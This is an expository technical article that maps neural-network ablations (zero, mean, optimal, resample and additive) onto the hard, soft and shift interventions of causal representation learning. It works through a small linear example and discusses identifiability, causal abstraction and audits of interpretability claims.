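# Zero, mean, resample and additive ablations compared with hard, soft and shift interventions in causal representation learning

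## Background: interventions, ablations and identifiability

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In an ablation, one of their standard experiments, they run a trained network, overwrite or alter an activation (an intermediate number or vector), let the rest of the computation continue, and observe the effect on the output. The site is where the edit happens, such as the output of an attention head (a component that carries information from one word position to another) or a single direction in a layer.

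Causal representation learning is a separate, mostly theoretical field that studies when data are sufficient to recover unobserved variables, such as the positions of objects in a set of photographs, and the causal relations among them. Many of its theorems require data from interventions, which are experiments or events that change how one of these variables is generated.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat ablations as interventions in the causal sense, and look to causal representation learning for the assumptions under which researchers can recover meaningful variables from activations. But "ablation" and "intervention" each cover several operations. Setting an activation to zero is a different edit from adding a vector to it, and causal theory has several kinds of intervention, with different guarantees for each.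 To apply a theorem from causal representation learning to an edit, researchers first need to establish which kind of intervention the edit is.

### Structural causal models and a running example

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes, which the literature calls its parents, and from a noise term that stands for everything else:

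$$z_i = m_i(z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, e_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of variable $i$, $m_i$ is a function and $e_i$ is the noise. The definition in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, by von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), adds two common conditions, that the noise terms are independent of one another and that the arrows from parents to children never form a loop. Without loops, one can compute each variable after its parents, starting with the variables that have none, so the noise terms together determine the value of every variable.

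The smallest interesting case has two variables, and it will serve as the running example:

$$z_1 = 2 + e_1, \qquad z_2 = z_1 + e_2,$$

with $e_1$ and $e_2$ independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The equals signs are assignments. Changing $z_1$ changes $z_2$, but the second equation gives nobody the right to solve for $z_1$ and conclude that changing $z_2$ would change $z_1$.

Both variables have mean 2. The variance of $z_1$ is 1, and $z_2$ inherits that and adds a 1 of its own. The covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of the pair off it, is therefore

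$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with inverse}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse of a covariance matrix goes by the name of precision matrix. For normally distributed variables, a zero off the diagonal means that two variables are independent once one holds all the others fixed. (With only two variables there are no others, so the $-1$ here just reflects that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are dependent.)

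The precision matrix earns its place in this subject because it falls apart neatly along the equations. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

$$-\tfrac12\left[(z_1-2)^2 + (z_2-z_1)^2\right],$$

which has one square per equation, each of them a squared noise term. Collecting coefficients gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

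Changing one equation affects only one matrix in this sum. For example, if the variance of $e_1$ rises from 1 to 3, all four entries of the covariance matrix change, to $\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$, because $z_2$ depends on $z_1$. In the precision matrix, only the top left entry changes, from 2 to 4/3. Squires, Seigal and colleagues base their analysis of linear models on this decomposition in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022).

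### Interventions as changes to one equation

An intervention replaces the equation of its target and leaves the other equations unchanged. The example target here is $z_2$, because it has a parent whose influence an intervention can remove.

A hard intervention, which many papers call perfect, removes the target variable's dependence on its parents. A deterministic hard intervention sets the variable to one fixed value, $z_2 = c$, and is usually written $do(z_2=c)$. A stochastic one draws $z_2$ from a distribution that does not depend on $z_1$. A soft or imperfect intervention changes how $z_2$ depends on $z_1$ without removing the dependence, for instance by halving the weight on $z_1$ to give $z_2 = 0.5z_1+e_2$.

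Some soft interventions do not change how a variable depends on its parents. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) defines a pure noise intervention as one that targets a variable with parents and changes only its noise term, by altering the variance, the mean, or both. A shift intervention only adds a constant $s$, as in $z_2 = z_1 + e_2 + s$, where $z_1$ is the parent and $e_2$ is the noise. *Anchor regression* (2018) describes a shift intuitively as an outside force that pushes a variable by some amount. A shift on a variable with parents is therefore a pure noise intervention, which is a type of soft intervention.

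The table works out each type for the running example, with one choice of numbers for each. Matrices appear row by row.

| Intervention on $z_2$ | New equation for $z_2$ | Means | Covariance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $z_1+e_2$ | (2, 2) | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] |
| Deterministic hard | $5$ | (2, 5) | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | does not exist |
| Stochastic hard | fresh normal draw, mean 2, variance 2 | (2, 2) | [[1, 0], [0, 2]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1/2]] |
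| Soft, new weight | $0.5z_1+e_2$ | (2, 1) | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]] | [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] |
| Pure noise, new variance | $z_1+2e_2$ | (2, 2) | [[1, 1], [1, 5]] | [[5/4, −1/4], [−1/4, 1/4]] |
| Shift | $z_1+e_2+3$ | (2, 5) | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] |

Two of the rows have the same means, (2, 5), but different distributions. Under $do(z_2=5)$, $z_2$ is exactly 5 in every sample. The shift also gives $z_2$ a mean of 5, but it leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so $z_2$ still rises and falls with $z_1$.

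In the stochastic hard row, the new draw has the same distribution that $z_2$ had before the intervention, so a plot of $z_2$ alone would not change. The intervention removes only the link between $z_2$ and $z_1$.

Only the deterministic hard intervention has no precision matrix, because the covariance matrix cannot be inverted when a variable is constant. The support of the distribution, which is the set of values it can produce, shrinks from the whole plane to a single line containing all pairs $(z_1,z_2)$. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) centres its approach on this change in support.

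Many papers also describe these interventions in terms of densities. The joint density factors as $p(z_1)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)$. In the notation of *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024), a soft intervention replaces the second factor with a different conditional density $q(z_2\mid z_1)$, while a stochastic hard intervention replaces it with a density $q(z_2)$ that does not depend on $z_1$. A shift by $s$ is the soft intervention with $q(z_2\mid z_1)=p(z_2-s\mid z_1)$.

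A shift also affects the target's descendants. Adding 3 to the equation for $z_1$ moves both means to 5, since $z_2$ depends on $z_1$. In a linear model, a shift only adds a constant to the target and to each of its descendants. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves this equivalence for linear models and states that it fails in general for nonlinear ones. For example, if the second equation were $z_2=z_1^2+e_2$, adding $s$ to $z_1$ would add $2sz_1+s^2$ to $z_2$, which differs from sample to sample.

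If a target has no parents, like $z_1$, there are no incoming edges to cut, and the distinction between hard and soft interventions disappears. Buchholz and colleagues count any change of mean or variance in a parentless variable as a perfect intervention. By their definition, adding 3 to $z_1$ is both a shift and a stochastic hard intervention.

Papers define the terms for interventions differently. Squires and colleagues order the types from most to least general as soft, perfect and do, so every hard intervention is also soft. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, also treat a hard intervention as a special case of a soft one, in which the distribution has collapsed onto a point. Buchholz and colleagues instead define imperfect interventions as those that are not perfect, so the two classes do not overlap. Papers also disagree about "do".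 *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* reserves it for setting a variable to a fixed value, whereas *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) allows the forced value to be random, which includes stochastic hard interventions.

From here on, a "hard" intervention removes a variable's dependence on its parents, and a "soft" one leaves some of it. "Deterministic" or "stochastic" precedes "hard" where the distinction matters. In theorems, "soft" can also have a wider sense that includes hard interventions, so a guarantee for soft interventions in that sense covers both. The proof in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, by Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), covers both in this way.

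In the narrower usage, $z_2 = 0.001z_1+e_2$ still counts as a soft intervention, even though soft interventions can approximate hard ones arbitrarily closely. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) raise this point in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, but argue that the distinction still holds because only a hard intervention isolates a variable from its direct causes.

### The problem of causal representation learning

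So far the variables have been in plain view. In causal representation learning nobody sees $z$. The analyst sees observations

$$x = f(z),$$

where $f$, the mixing function, is unknown, and so are the latent variables $z$. Ahuja and colleagues use pictures of two balls as an illustration. The latent variables are the coordinates of the balls, the observation is the grid of pixels, and $f$ is whatever process turns positions into pictures. The position of the first ball influences where the second one ends up. The task is to get the coordinates back from the pictures, up to some tolerable ambiguity, and to learn which coordinate influences which.

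Causal representation learning starts from several datasets. Usually one is observational, meaning that nobody intervened, and in each of the others an intervention has changed the equation of some latent variable. All the datasets share the same $f$, which Jin and Syrgkanis call their main assumption. The approach depends on this because, if the camera changed whenever a ball moved, a difference between two sets of pictures could come from the camera or the ball. The equations that the intervention did not target also stay the same.

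The analyst often does not know which latent variable an intervention targeted, and the samples usually do not come in before-and-after pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of single-cell measurements in genomics, which often destroy the cell, so each cell yields data under only one condition. Without pairs, the analyst can compare only the distributions under each condition.

The observation $x$ must also contain enough information to recover $z$. The standard condition is that $f$ is injective, meaning that different settings of the latent variables produce different observations. Many theorems also assume that $f$ and its inverse are smooth. The image of $f$ is the set of observations that the latent variables can produce. In the picture example, this set is a tiny part of the space of pixel grids, because most grids don't show a pair of balls.

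For the running example, let

$$x_1 = z_1+z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_1-z_2.$$

Without interventions, the observations have means (4, 0) and covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Anyone who knew $f$ could invert it, since $z_1$ is half the sum of the observations and $z_2$ is half their difference. The image of $f$ is the whole plane, so every pair of observations corresponds to some $z$.

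A single dataset is not enough to identify the causal structure, because an unknown $f$ can include the effect of one latent variable on another. For example, let $w_1=2+e_1$ and $w_2=e_2$ be independent, and mix them as $x_1=2w_1+w_2$ and $x_2=-w_2$. This model produces exactly the same observations as the running example, but neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ causes the other. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same pair of equations to make this point, and von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the general version, in which the noise terms are treated as the latent variables.

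### Grades of identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Latent variables are never identifiable in this strict sense, because a change in $f$ can compensate for swapping the labels of $z_1$ and $z_2$, or for measuring $z_1$ in different units, and yield the same observations. Identifiability results therefore hold up to a stated ambiguity, and some ambiguities leave much more undetermined than others.

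The strongest grade is identifiability up to permutation and scaling, where each recovered variable is one true variable times a non-zero constant, in an unknown order. In the running example, $(3z_2, -z_1)$ would qualify. Zhang and colleagues also allow an unknown offset, so $3z_2+7$ would qualify as well as $3z_2$. When both $f$ and the causal equations may take any smooth form, an arbitrary smooth and invertible rescaling of each variable, such as $z_2+z_2^3$, replaces the constant. Varici and colleagues also call this perfect recovery, reasonably, since no recovered variable mixes two true ones.

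Identifiability up to a linear map is much weaker. The recovered vector is $\hat z = Tz$ for some invertible matrix $T$, perhaps plus a constant vector, so every recovered variable may be a mixture of all the true ones. In the running example this guarantee adds nothing, because the mixing function is linear and the raw observations $x$ already satisfy it. The guarantee is useful when $f$ is nonlinear, because meeting it removes the nonlinearity and leaves only the choice of axes undetermined.

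Identifiability up to mixing with some parents lies between these. The recovered version of $z_i$ may contain $z_i$ and certain of its parents, but nothing else. Varici et al. and Jin and Syrgkanis specify which parents by defining a surrounding parent. A parent $j$ surrounds $i$ if every child of $i$ is also a child of $j$. The ambiguity arises because any effect of $i$ on a child could then be mistaken for an effect of $j$. In the running example, $z_2$ has no children, so $z_1$ surrounds it trivially. The analyst would recover $z_1$ up to scale, but would recover $z_2$ only as some combination $bz_2 + cz_1$, with $b$ nonzero and $c$ unknown.

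A looser variant allows all ancestors into the mixture. The two variants are the same for two variables but can differ for three. In the chain $z_1\to z_2\to z_3$, $z_1$ has no direct effect on $z_3$, so it does not surround $z_2$, and the stricter variant recovers $z_2$ without any $z_1$ mixed in. Under the ancestor rule, the recovered $z_2$ may still contain some $z_1$.

At the weakest grade in use, the analyst learns only the causal order, meaning which variables are ancestors of which, and not the variables' values or even all the direct arrows. At this grade, the analyst cannot distinguish the chain above from the same chain with an extra arrow from $z_1$ to $z_3$, because both have the same ancestor relations.

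How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. It recovers the concepts that vary, up to permutation and scaling, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it won't recover either one separately. That is not good enough for somebody who wants to edit sentiment without changing topic.

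### Ablations as formulas

A neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the input as the noise terms, the activations and output as the variables, and the network's operations as the equations. In the ordinary feedforward networks it considers, the equations are deterministic and the activations have no noise of their own, so all randomness comes from the input.

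Researchers can also rewrite any equation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or manipulate as precisely.

Let $u$ be the network's input, since $x$ already denotes observations, and let $h(u)$ be the activation at the chosen site. An ablation replaces $h(u)$ with a new activation $\tilde h(u)$. The last column of the table shows the result for a toy site where $h$ takes the values 1, 2 and 6 on three equally likely inputs.

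| Ablation | New activation $\tilde h(u)$ | Toy site, originally 1, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(U)]$ | 3, 3, 3 |
| Optimal | the constant $c^*$ that harms performance least | about 3.7 each time, if the network squares $h$ |
| Resample | $h(U')$, with $U'$ drawn independently of $u$ | for example 6, 1, 1 |
| Additive, fixed vector | $h(u)+v$ | 3, 4, 8 for $v=2$ |
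| Additive, noise | $h(u)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | for example 1.3, 1.6, 6.4 |

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. The mean, however, depends on which inputs one averages over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeats them with a mean over deliberately corrupted inputs.

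Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Write $M(u)$ for the network's output and $M(u;c)$ for its output when the activation at the site is $c$. The optimal constant is

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(M(U;c),\,M(U)\big)\right],$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the ablated output lies from the original one. No closed formula exists in general, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

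The mean activation is not always the best constant to insert. If the rest of the network squares the activation at the toy site, the original outputs are 1, 4 and 36. The constant output that minimizes squared error is their average, about 13.7, which requires an activation of about 3.7. Mean ablation would insert 3 and produce 9.

Unlike all of these, resample ablation inserts a value that varies from run to run. The inserted values average to the mean, but a single draw can be far from it. At the toy site, the mean is 3, which no input produces, while resampling inserts only 1, 2 or 6.

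*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for a procedure that pairs each input with a chosen counterpart. Heimersheim and Nanda do something similar when they run a network on "The Colosseum is in" while inserting activations saved from "The Louvre is in". The counterpart shares most of its words with the original, so the inserted value still carries information about the input. From here on, "resample ablation" means an independent draw.

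Li and Janson call an ablation total if the inserted value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if the value may depend on the input. Zero, mean, optimal and resample ablation are all total. Inserting activations from a matched counterpart is partial, and so is adding Gaussian noise, because the original activation remains in the sum.

"Additive ablation" is therefore a loose name, because to ablate is to remove, and adding a known vector $v$ removes nothing. Anyone who knows $v$ can subtract it again. Adding random noise does make the original value harder to recover, and larger noise makes it harder still. The best-known use of noise in language models is causal tracing, which adds it at the start of the network, to the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the result is highly sensitive to the noise level. With noise only slightly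 weaker than in the original experiments, the network can still complete the prompt correctly.

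## What counts as the latent variable inside a network

An ablation formula specifies how an activation is changed, but not what role the activation plays in $x=f(z)$. We can't apply a theorem about recovering $z$ from $x$ to a network until we decide what $z$ and $x$ are. There are two reasonable choices, and they lead to quite different conclusions.

Both start by treating the network as a causal model in which all the randomness comes from the input. The input, which the researcher can observe, replaces the separate noise terms that a general structural causal model has for each variable.

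In what might be called the site reading, the latent variable is the activation that the researcher edits, the observations are later activations or the output, and $f$ is the rest of the network. In the concept reading, the observations are a layer's activations, and the latent variables are concepts, such as the sentiment or topic of a text, that the network has mixed into those activations.

### The site reading

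*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the site reading to classify edits. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention on that neuron, because its value no longer depends on earlier layers. Replacing the computation of a group of neurons with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) is a soft intervention, because the result still depends on the group's input. Geiger and colleagues use similar definitions, except that their soft interventions can replace the old function with any other, so hard interventions are a special case of soft ones.

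They also define a wider class of edits that build the new function from the old one. Adding a vector to an activation is one such edit, so adding $v$ twice adds $2v$. If a researcher instead zeroes a neuron and then sets it to its mean, the second edit overwrites the first.

The site reading suits the theorems well in several respects. The researcher knows the intervention target, which is more than many theorems require. The weights stay the same from run to run, so the assumption of a shared $f$ holds by construction.

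Injectivity is less certain. If the rest of the network squares an activation, the values 2 and −2 produce the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, argues that this is roughly true in practice, and proves it for transformers with random initial weights (almost surely, and ignoring rounding). If so, two inputs that differ at one layer also differ at every later layer, and $f$ loses no information when applied to whole layers of activations that inputs produce. But the argument does not cover edited activations that no input produces, or the final answer, which may be a single word.

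The bigger problem is that there is hardly anything to identify. A proof that one can recover $z$ from $x$ is useful when $z$ is hidden and $f$ is unknown, but here the researcher can print $z$ and has the weights that define $f$. Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. The order and scale of the variables are also known, since the researcher chose the site and reads its value directly.

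Researchers may still be uncertain about averages, but that is ordinary sampling error. Asiaee writes the result of an ablation experiment as the mean of a score between 0 and 1, taken over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of edits. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives the number of independent runs that suffice to come within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$:

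$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. More runs can make the sampling error arbitrarily small, but a failure of identifiability would remain even with infinitely many runs.

### The concept reading

The concept reading has the opposite strengths. Concepts are hidden, the map from concepts to activations is unknown, and single neurons are probably the wrong units. Researchers have long known that some neurons help represent several concepts at once, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that individual activations are insufficient as units of analysis.

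They illustrate the point with a network that outputs 1 only if two input bits are both 1. Its middle layer has two neurons, which encode the bits rotated by 20 degrees, so the bits (1, 0) appear as roughly (0.94, −0.34). Neither neuron corresponds to either bit, but rotating the layer back by 20 degrees recovers both.

The running example behaves the same way. Let $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_1-z_2$ be two neurons, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the concepts. Suppose that on some input $z_1=1$ and $z_2=3$, so the neurons read $(4,-2)$. A researcher now sets $x_2$ to 0 and keeps $x_1$. The neurons read $(4,0)$, and the only concept values that match are the solutions of

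$$z_1+z_2=4,\qquad z_1-z_2=0,$$

which are $z_1=z_2=2$. Both concepts have changed. In general the edit forces $z_1=z_2=x_1/2$, so it replaces each concept with the average of the two. (The mean of $x_2$ is 0, so mean ablation would do exactly the same.)

This edit targets two concepts, so it is not the single-concept intervention, hard or otherwise, that the standard theorems assume. After the edit, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal, and each has variance 5/4. Intervening on $z_2$ alone would have left the variance of $z_1$ at 1, and intervening on $z_1$ alone would have left $z_2$ scattered around $z_1$ with variance 1. When there are more neurons than concepts, an edit can also move the activations outside the image of $f$, where no concept values correspond to them.

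Setting $z_2$ to 0 without changing $z_1$ requires setting both neurons to $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which on the input above moves them from $(4,-2)$ to $(1,1)$. Geiger and colleagues define this kind of edit in general as translating the activations into new coordinates with an invertible map, editing them there, and translating them back. This requires knowing the right coordinates, which the researcher is still trying to identify.

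Even a well-aimed edit to a layer provides no new evidence about $f$. In causal representation learning, interventional data are informative because the latent variables change and the unknown $f$ turns them into new observations. When a researcher overwrites $x_2$ by hand, $f$ plays no part. Anyone who has the original activations can produce the edited ones by setting one column to zero, without running the network again. If a theorem seemed to extract information about $f$ from the edited layer, all of it would come from the assumption that the edit changed a single concept, which is false in this example.

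New evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the later layers or the input. The researcher could not have read the later layers' response to the edit from the original activations. Changing the input, for example the sentiment of a text, makes the network itself produce activations under a changed concept, which is much closer to what the theorems describe. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method for pairs of texts that relies on such changes and needs no ablation to recover its concepts. They add that recovering a concept uniquely does not show that the network computes with it, and that finding out requires an intervention on the activations. This suggests varying the inputs to identify concepts and using ablations to test whether the network uses them.

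A network may also have no true concepts to recover. Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability has no true concept labels, and redefine the goal in terms of what the available interactions can reveal. In their example, a researcher can't distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. On this view, a guarantee covers the distinctions that the researcher's experiments can detect, and doesn't establish a uniquely correct list of concepts.

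### Which variables respond to an edit

In a structural causal model, an intervention on a variable also affects its descendants, because their equations still apply. Likewise, when a researcher edits an activation in layer 5 of a network, the network computes all later layers from the edited value, using the same weights. This matches what the theorems assume, as long as the researcher does not freeze any later activations.

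Editing one variable in a layer does not change the other variables in that layer, so even an edit that changes exactly the intended variable can differ from the intervention in the theorem. Suppose that, for the earlier input with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=3$, both concepts are in one layer and the network used $z_1$ to compute $z_2$ before that layer. A researcher who knows $f$ sets $z_1$ to 0 in that layer. The value of $z_2$ stays at 3 because it has already been computed. Under $do(z_1=0)$ it would have dropped to 2, since $z_2=z_1+e_2$ and $e_2=2$ on this input.

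One might respond by giving up the arrows between variables in the same layer. That creates a different problem, because these variables are usually correlated through causes they share. Let three independent parts of the input, each with variance 1, feed two neurons:

$$a=u_1+u_2,\qquad b=u_1+u_3.$$

Each neuron has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Zeroing either one leaves the other exactly as it was.

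The definition by von Kügelgen and colleagues requires independent noise terms. No linear causal model of $a$ and $b$ alone meets this requirement and fits, because $u_1$ enters both noise terms. Without an arrow between $a$ and $b$, their covariance would have to be 0. An arrow from $a$ to $b$ gives $b=a/2$ plus noise of variance 3/2. The model then predicts that zeroing $a$ cuts the variance of $b$ from 2 to 3/2, but the variance stays at 2. An arrow from $b$ to $a$ fails in the same way when the researcher zeroes $b$.

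Adding $u_1$ as a third variable repairs the model, with $u_2$ and $u_3$ as independent noises. But if a model of a real network includes every earlier activation that a neuron depends on, the neuron is an exact function of its parents and has no noise left. In the example, adding $u_2$ as well makes $a$ an exact sum of two other variables. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and arguments that rely on precision matrices or joint densities do not apply.

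For the noises to be independent, each activation in the model would have to draw on some part of the input that no other activation draws on except through it, and these parts would have to vary independently. There is little reason to expect this in a language model, because the words of a text depend on one another. Researchers can still measure the effect of an ablation by running the network, but the independence of the noises matters if they want to substitute a layer's activations for $z$ in a theorem.

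### Causal abstraction as a link between the two readings

Geiger and colleagues connect activations to concepts by a different route, called causal abstraction. The researcher starts with a hypothesis: a small algorithm whose variables people can understand, plus an alignment. The alignment assigns a group of activations to each variable and translates their values into values of that variable. If $\tau$ translates states of the network and $\omega$ translates edits, the hypothesis holds exactly when

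$$\tau(\text{network under edit } i)=\text{algorithm under edit } \omega(i)$$

for every edit $i$ that has a translation. Causal representation learning tries to derive the latent variables from data. Here the researcher proposes them, and the edits test the proposal.

In Geiger and colleagues' worked example, an algorithm takes two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. It first checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer represent the first check and four others represent the second. If the input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the output is False. Copying in the values of the first four neurons from a run whose first pair was a square and a triangle should change the output to True, because both checks then indicate a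 mismatch. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and about half a million ways to combine one input with copied values for both checks. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

The alignment covers only activation values that some input produces. Copying values from another run always satisfies this condition, but zeroing a group of neurons may not. Even when the alignment assigns a meaning to zero, that meaning may not be "absent". The network in the example uses absolute differences between the codes of the two shapes. If its first four neurons hold those differences, setting all four to zero gives the rest of the network the values that a matching pair would produce.

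For trained networks, researchers usually search for the alignment, often among rotations of the layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment can instead be any invertible function of each layer, any algorithm fits any network under five assumptions, including that every layer preserves all information about the input and that the network solves the task.

Their experiments also include networks that cannot do the task. One task is to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the swaps. In the largest model they trained alignments for, linear alignments came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

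The theorem does not guarantee that an alignment learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Also, one of the algorithms they tried on a simpler task stayed near 50% with every type of alignment, which they attribute to a lack of capacity in the alignment map. Still, the result raises the same difficulty as an unrestricted $f$ in causal representation learning. Agreement under edits is weak evidence of which concepts a network uses unless one also assumes something about how it encodes them, usually that the encoding is linear.

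### What researchers state and what they leave out

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity they want to estimate, such as the average change in refusal probability over a given set of prompts when one head's output is replaced with its mean. The intervention class is the set of edits the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the evidence.

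The equivalence class can be fairly large for some purposes. Recovering the concepts up to an affine map is enough to sort texts into two categories with a linear classifier. Editing one piece of knowledge without changing anything else requires recovering each element separately.

An audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers examined how well the claims matched their evidence. It used a three-level scale: association, the effect of an intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Ablations give evidence at the second level. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used wording that can be read as a stronger claim than the method supports. Typical cases use the word "encodes" to describe the result of swapping activations, or call a set of components "the circuit", as if there could be no other.

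A language model did the original coding behind that figure, and when seven models classified the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The coding also counted hedged claims, such as "may encode", at full strength. For 12 claims, the gap rested only on conventional phrasing, and reclassifying them as having no gap lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit concerns wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

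The choice between the two readings also matters for their third level, where they hold that ablation and patching lack the structural model that a counterfactual requires. They are right about concepts. For activations, the network is itself the structural model and the input is its only noise, so rerunning the same input with the edit gives the exact counterfactual output. A researcher can then check whether an output would have changed without a particular head's contribution, given a definition of "without", but can't check whether it would have changed without the concept of honesty until somebody has identified that concept.

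In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers treat an explanation's performance on tests as support for a causal claim without listing the assumptions that would connect the two. For studies that ablate single neurons, two such assumptions are that the relevant representation is concentrated in a few neurons or a small subspace, and that the ablation removes all of it. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, zeroing one neuron violates both.

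Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a performance measure as causal support outright. A second audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, also found no such section. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has one, so the second audit adds little to the first. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers deliberately, and acknowledge that such a selection cannot show how common the problem is. They ask only that papers name the strategy, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if it fails.

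### Whether a working method needs a guarantee

Many researchers would reply that none of this matters if the method works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and co-authors, who propose judging interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. There have been many successes. For example, adding a vector to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Lin and Liu's rule partly accommodates the objection, since it would apply only to papers that use causal language.

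Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody rephrases the question, and classifiers on activations that fail on new kinds of text. A proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal, and they regard this as an identifiability requirement. When an assumption is explicit, researchers also know what to check in advance and what kind of failure to expect.

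The reply is most convincing when people can check the assumption, for example by reading a set of texts to see whether sentiment and topic vary separately. As long as $f$ is unknown, people cannot check whether an edit changed a single concept, and a theorem then offers little that testing on new prompts would not. Joshi and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that extensive robustness testing goes some way towards reliability in deployment, and they leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict failures before they happen.

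## Zero and mean ablation as hard interventions

Zero, mean and optimal ablation all replace an activation with a constant. Each is therefore a deterministic hard intervention, $do(z=c)$, and they differ only in the value of $c$. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses this formalism to shrink trained networks. The intervention $do(a_j:=c)$ cuts the connections into neuron $j$ and sends $c$ to everything downstream. If the next layer computes $Wa+b$ from the activations $a$, the neuron now contributes the same vector $cW_j$ on every input, where $W_j$ is the column of weights leading out of it. One can then delete the neuron and move its contribution into the bias:

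$$b' = b + cW_j.$$

All three ablations of a neuron leave the same smaller network except for the bias. The causal model here describes the network's computation, and Asiaee does not claim that its variables match causes in the outside world.

### The choice of constant

Classifying zero and mean ablation as hard interventions gives no reason to prefer one constant to another, because every constant cuts the same incoming connections. Both ablations remove all dependence on the input, but they give the rest of the network different fixed values. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over a reference set and the current input's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation, but the average is the same for every input, so keeping it preserves no information about the current one.

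Any preference must come from a criterion outside the causal theory. Li and Janson use the loss, since they want to know how well the network could have done without the component. They prove that the optimal constant has the lowest expected loss of any total ablation, including those that insert random values. This is because, if the inserted value is independent of the input, the expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses for the individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

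Zero also has a weakness that the other two constants lack. Suppose we rewrite a network so that one site stores its usual value plus 10 and the next layer subtracts 10. The network's outputs stay the same, and so do the effects of mean and optimal ablation, because both constants also rise by 10. But setting the site to 0 now does what setting it to −10 did in the original network. This is one way to see why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value for a component. Similarly, an identifiability theorem that recovers a variable only up to shift and scale doesn't determine which of its values is zero, so "set the recovered variable to zero" is not yet a well-defined instruction.

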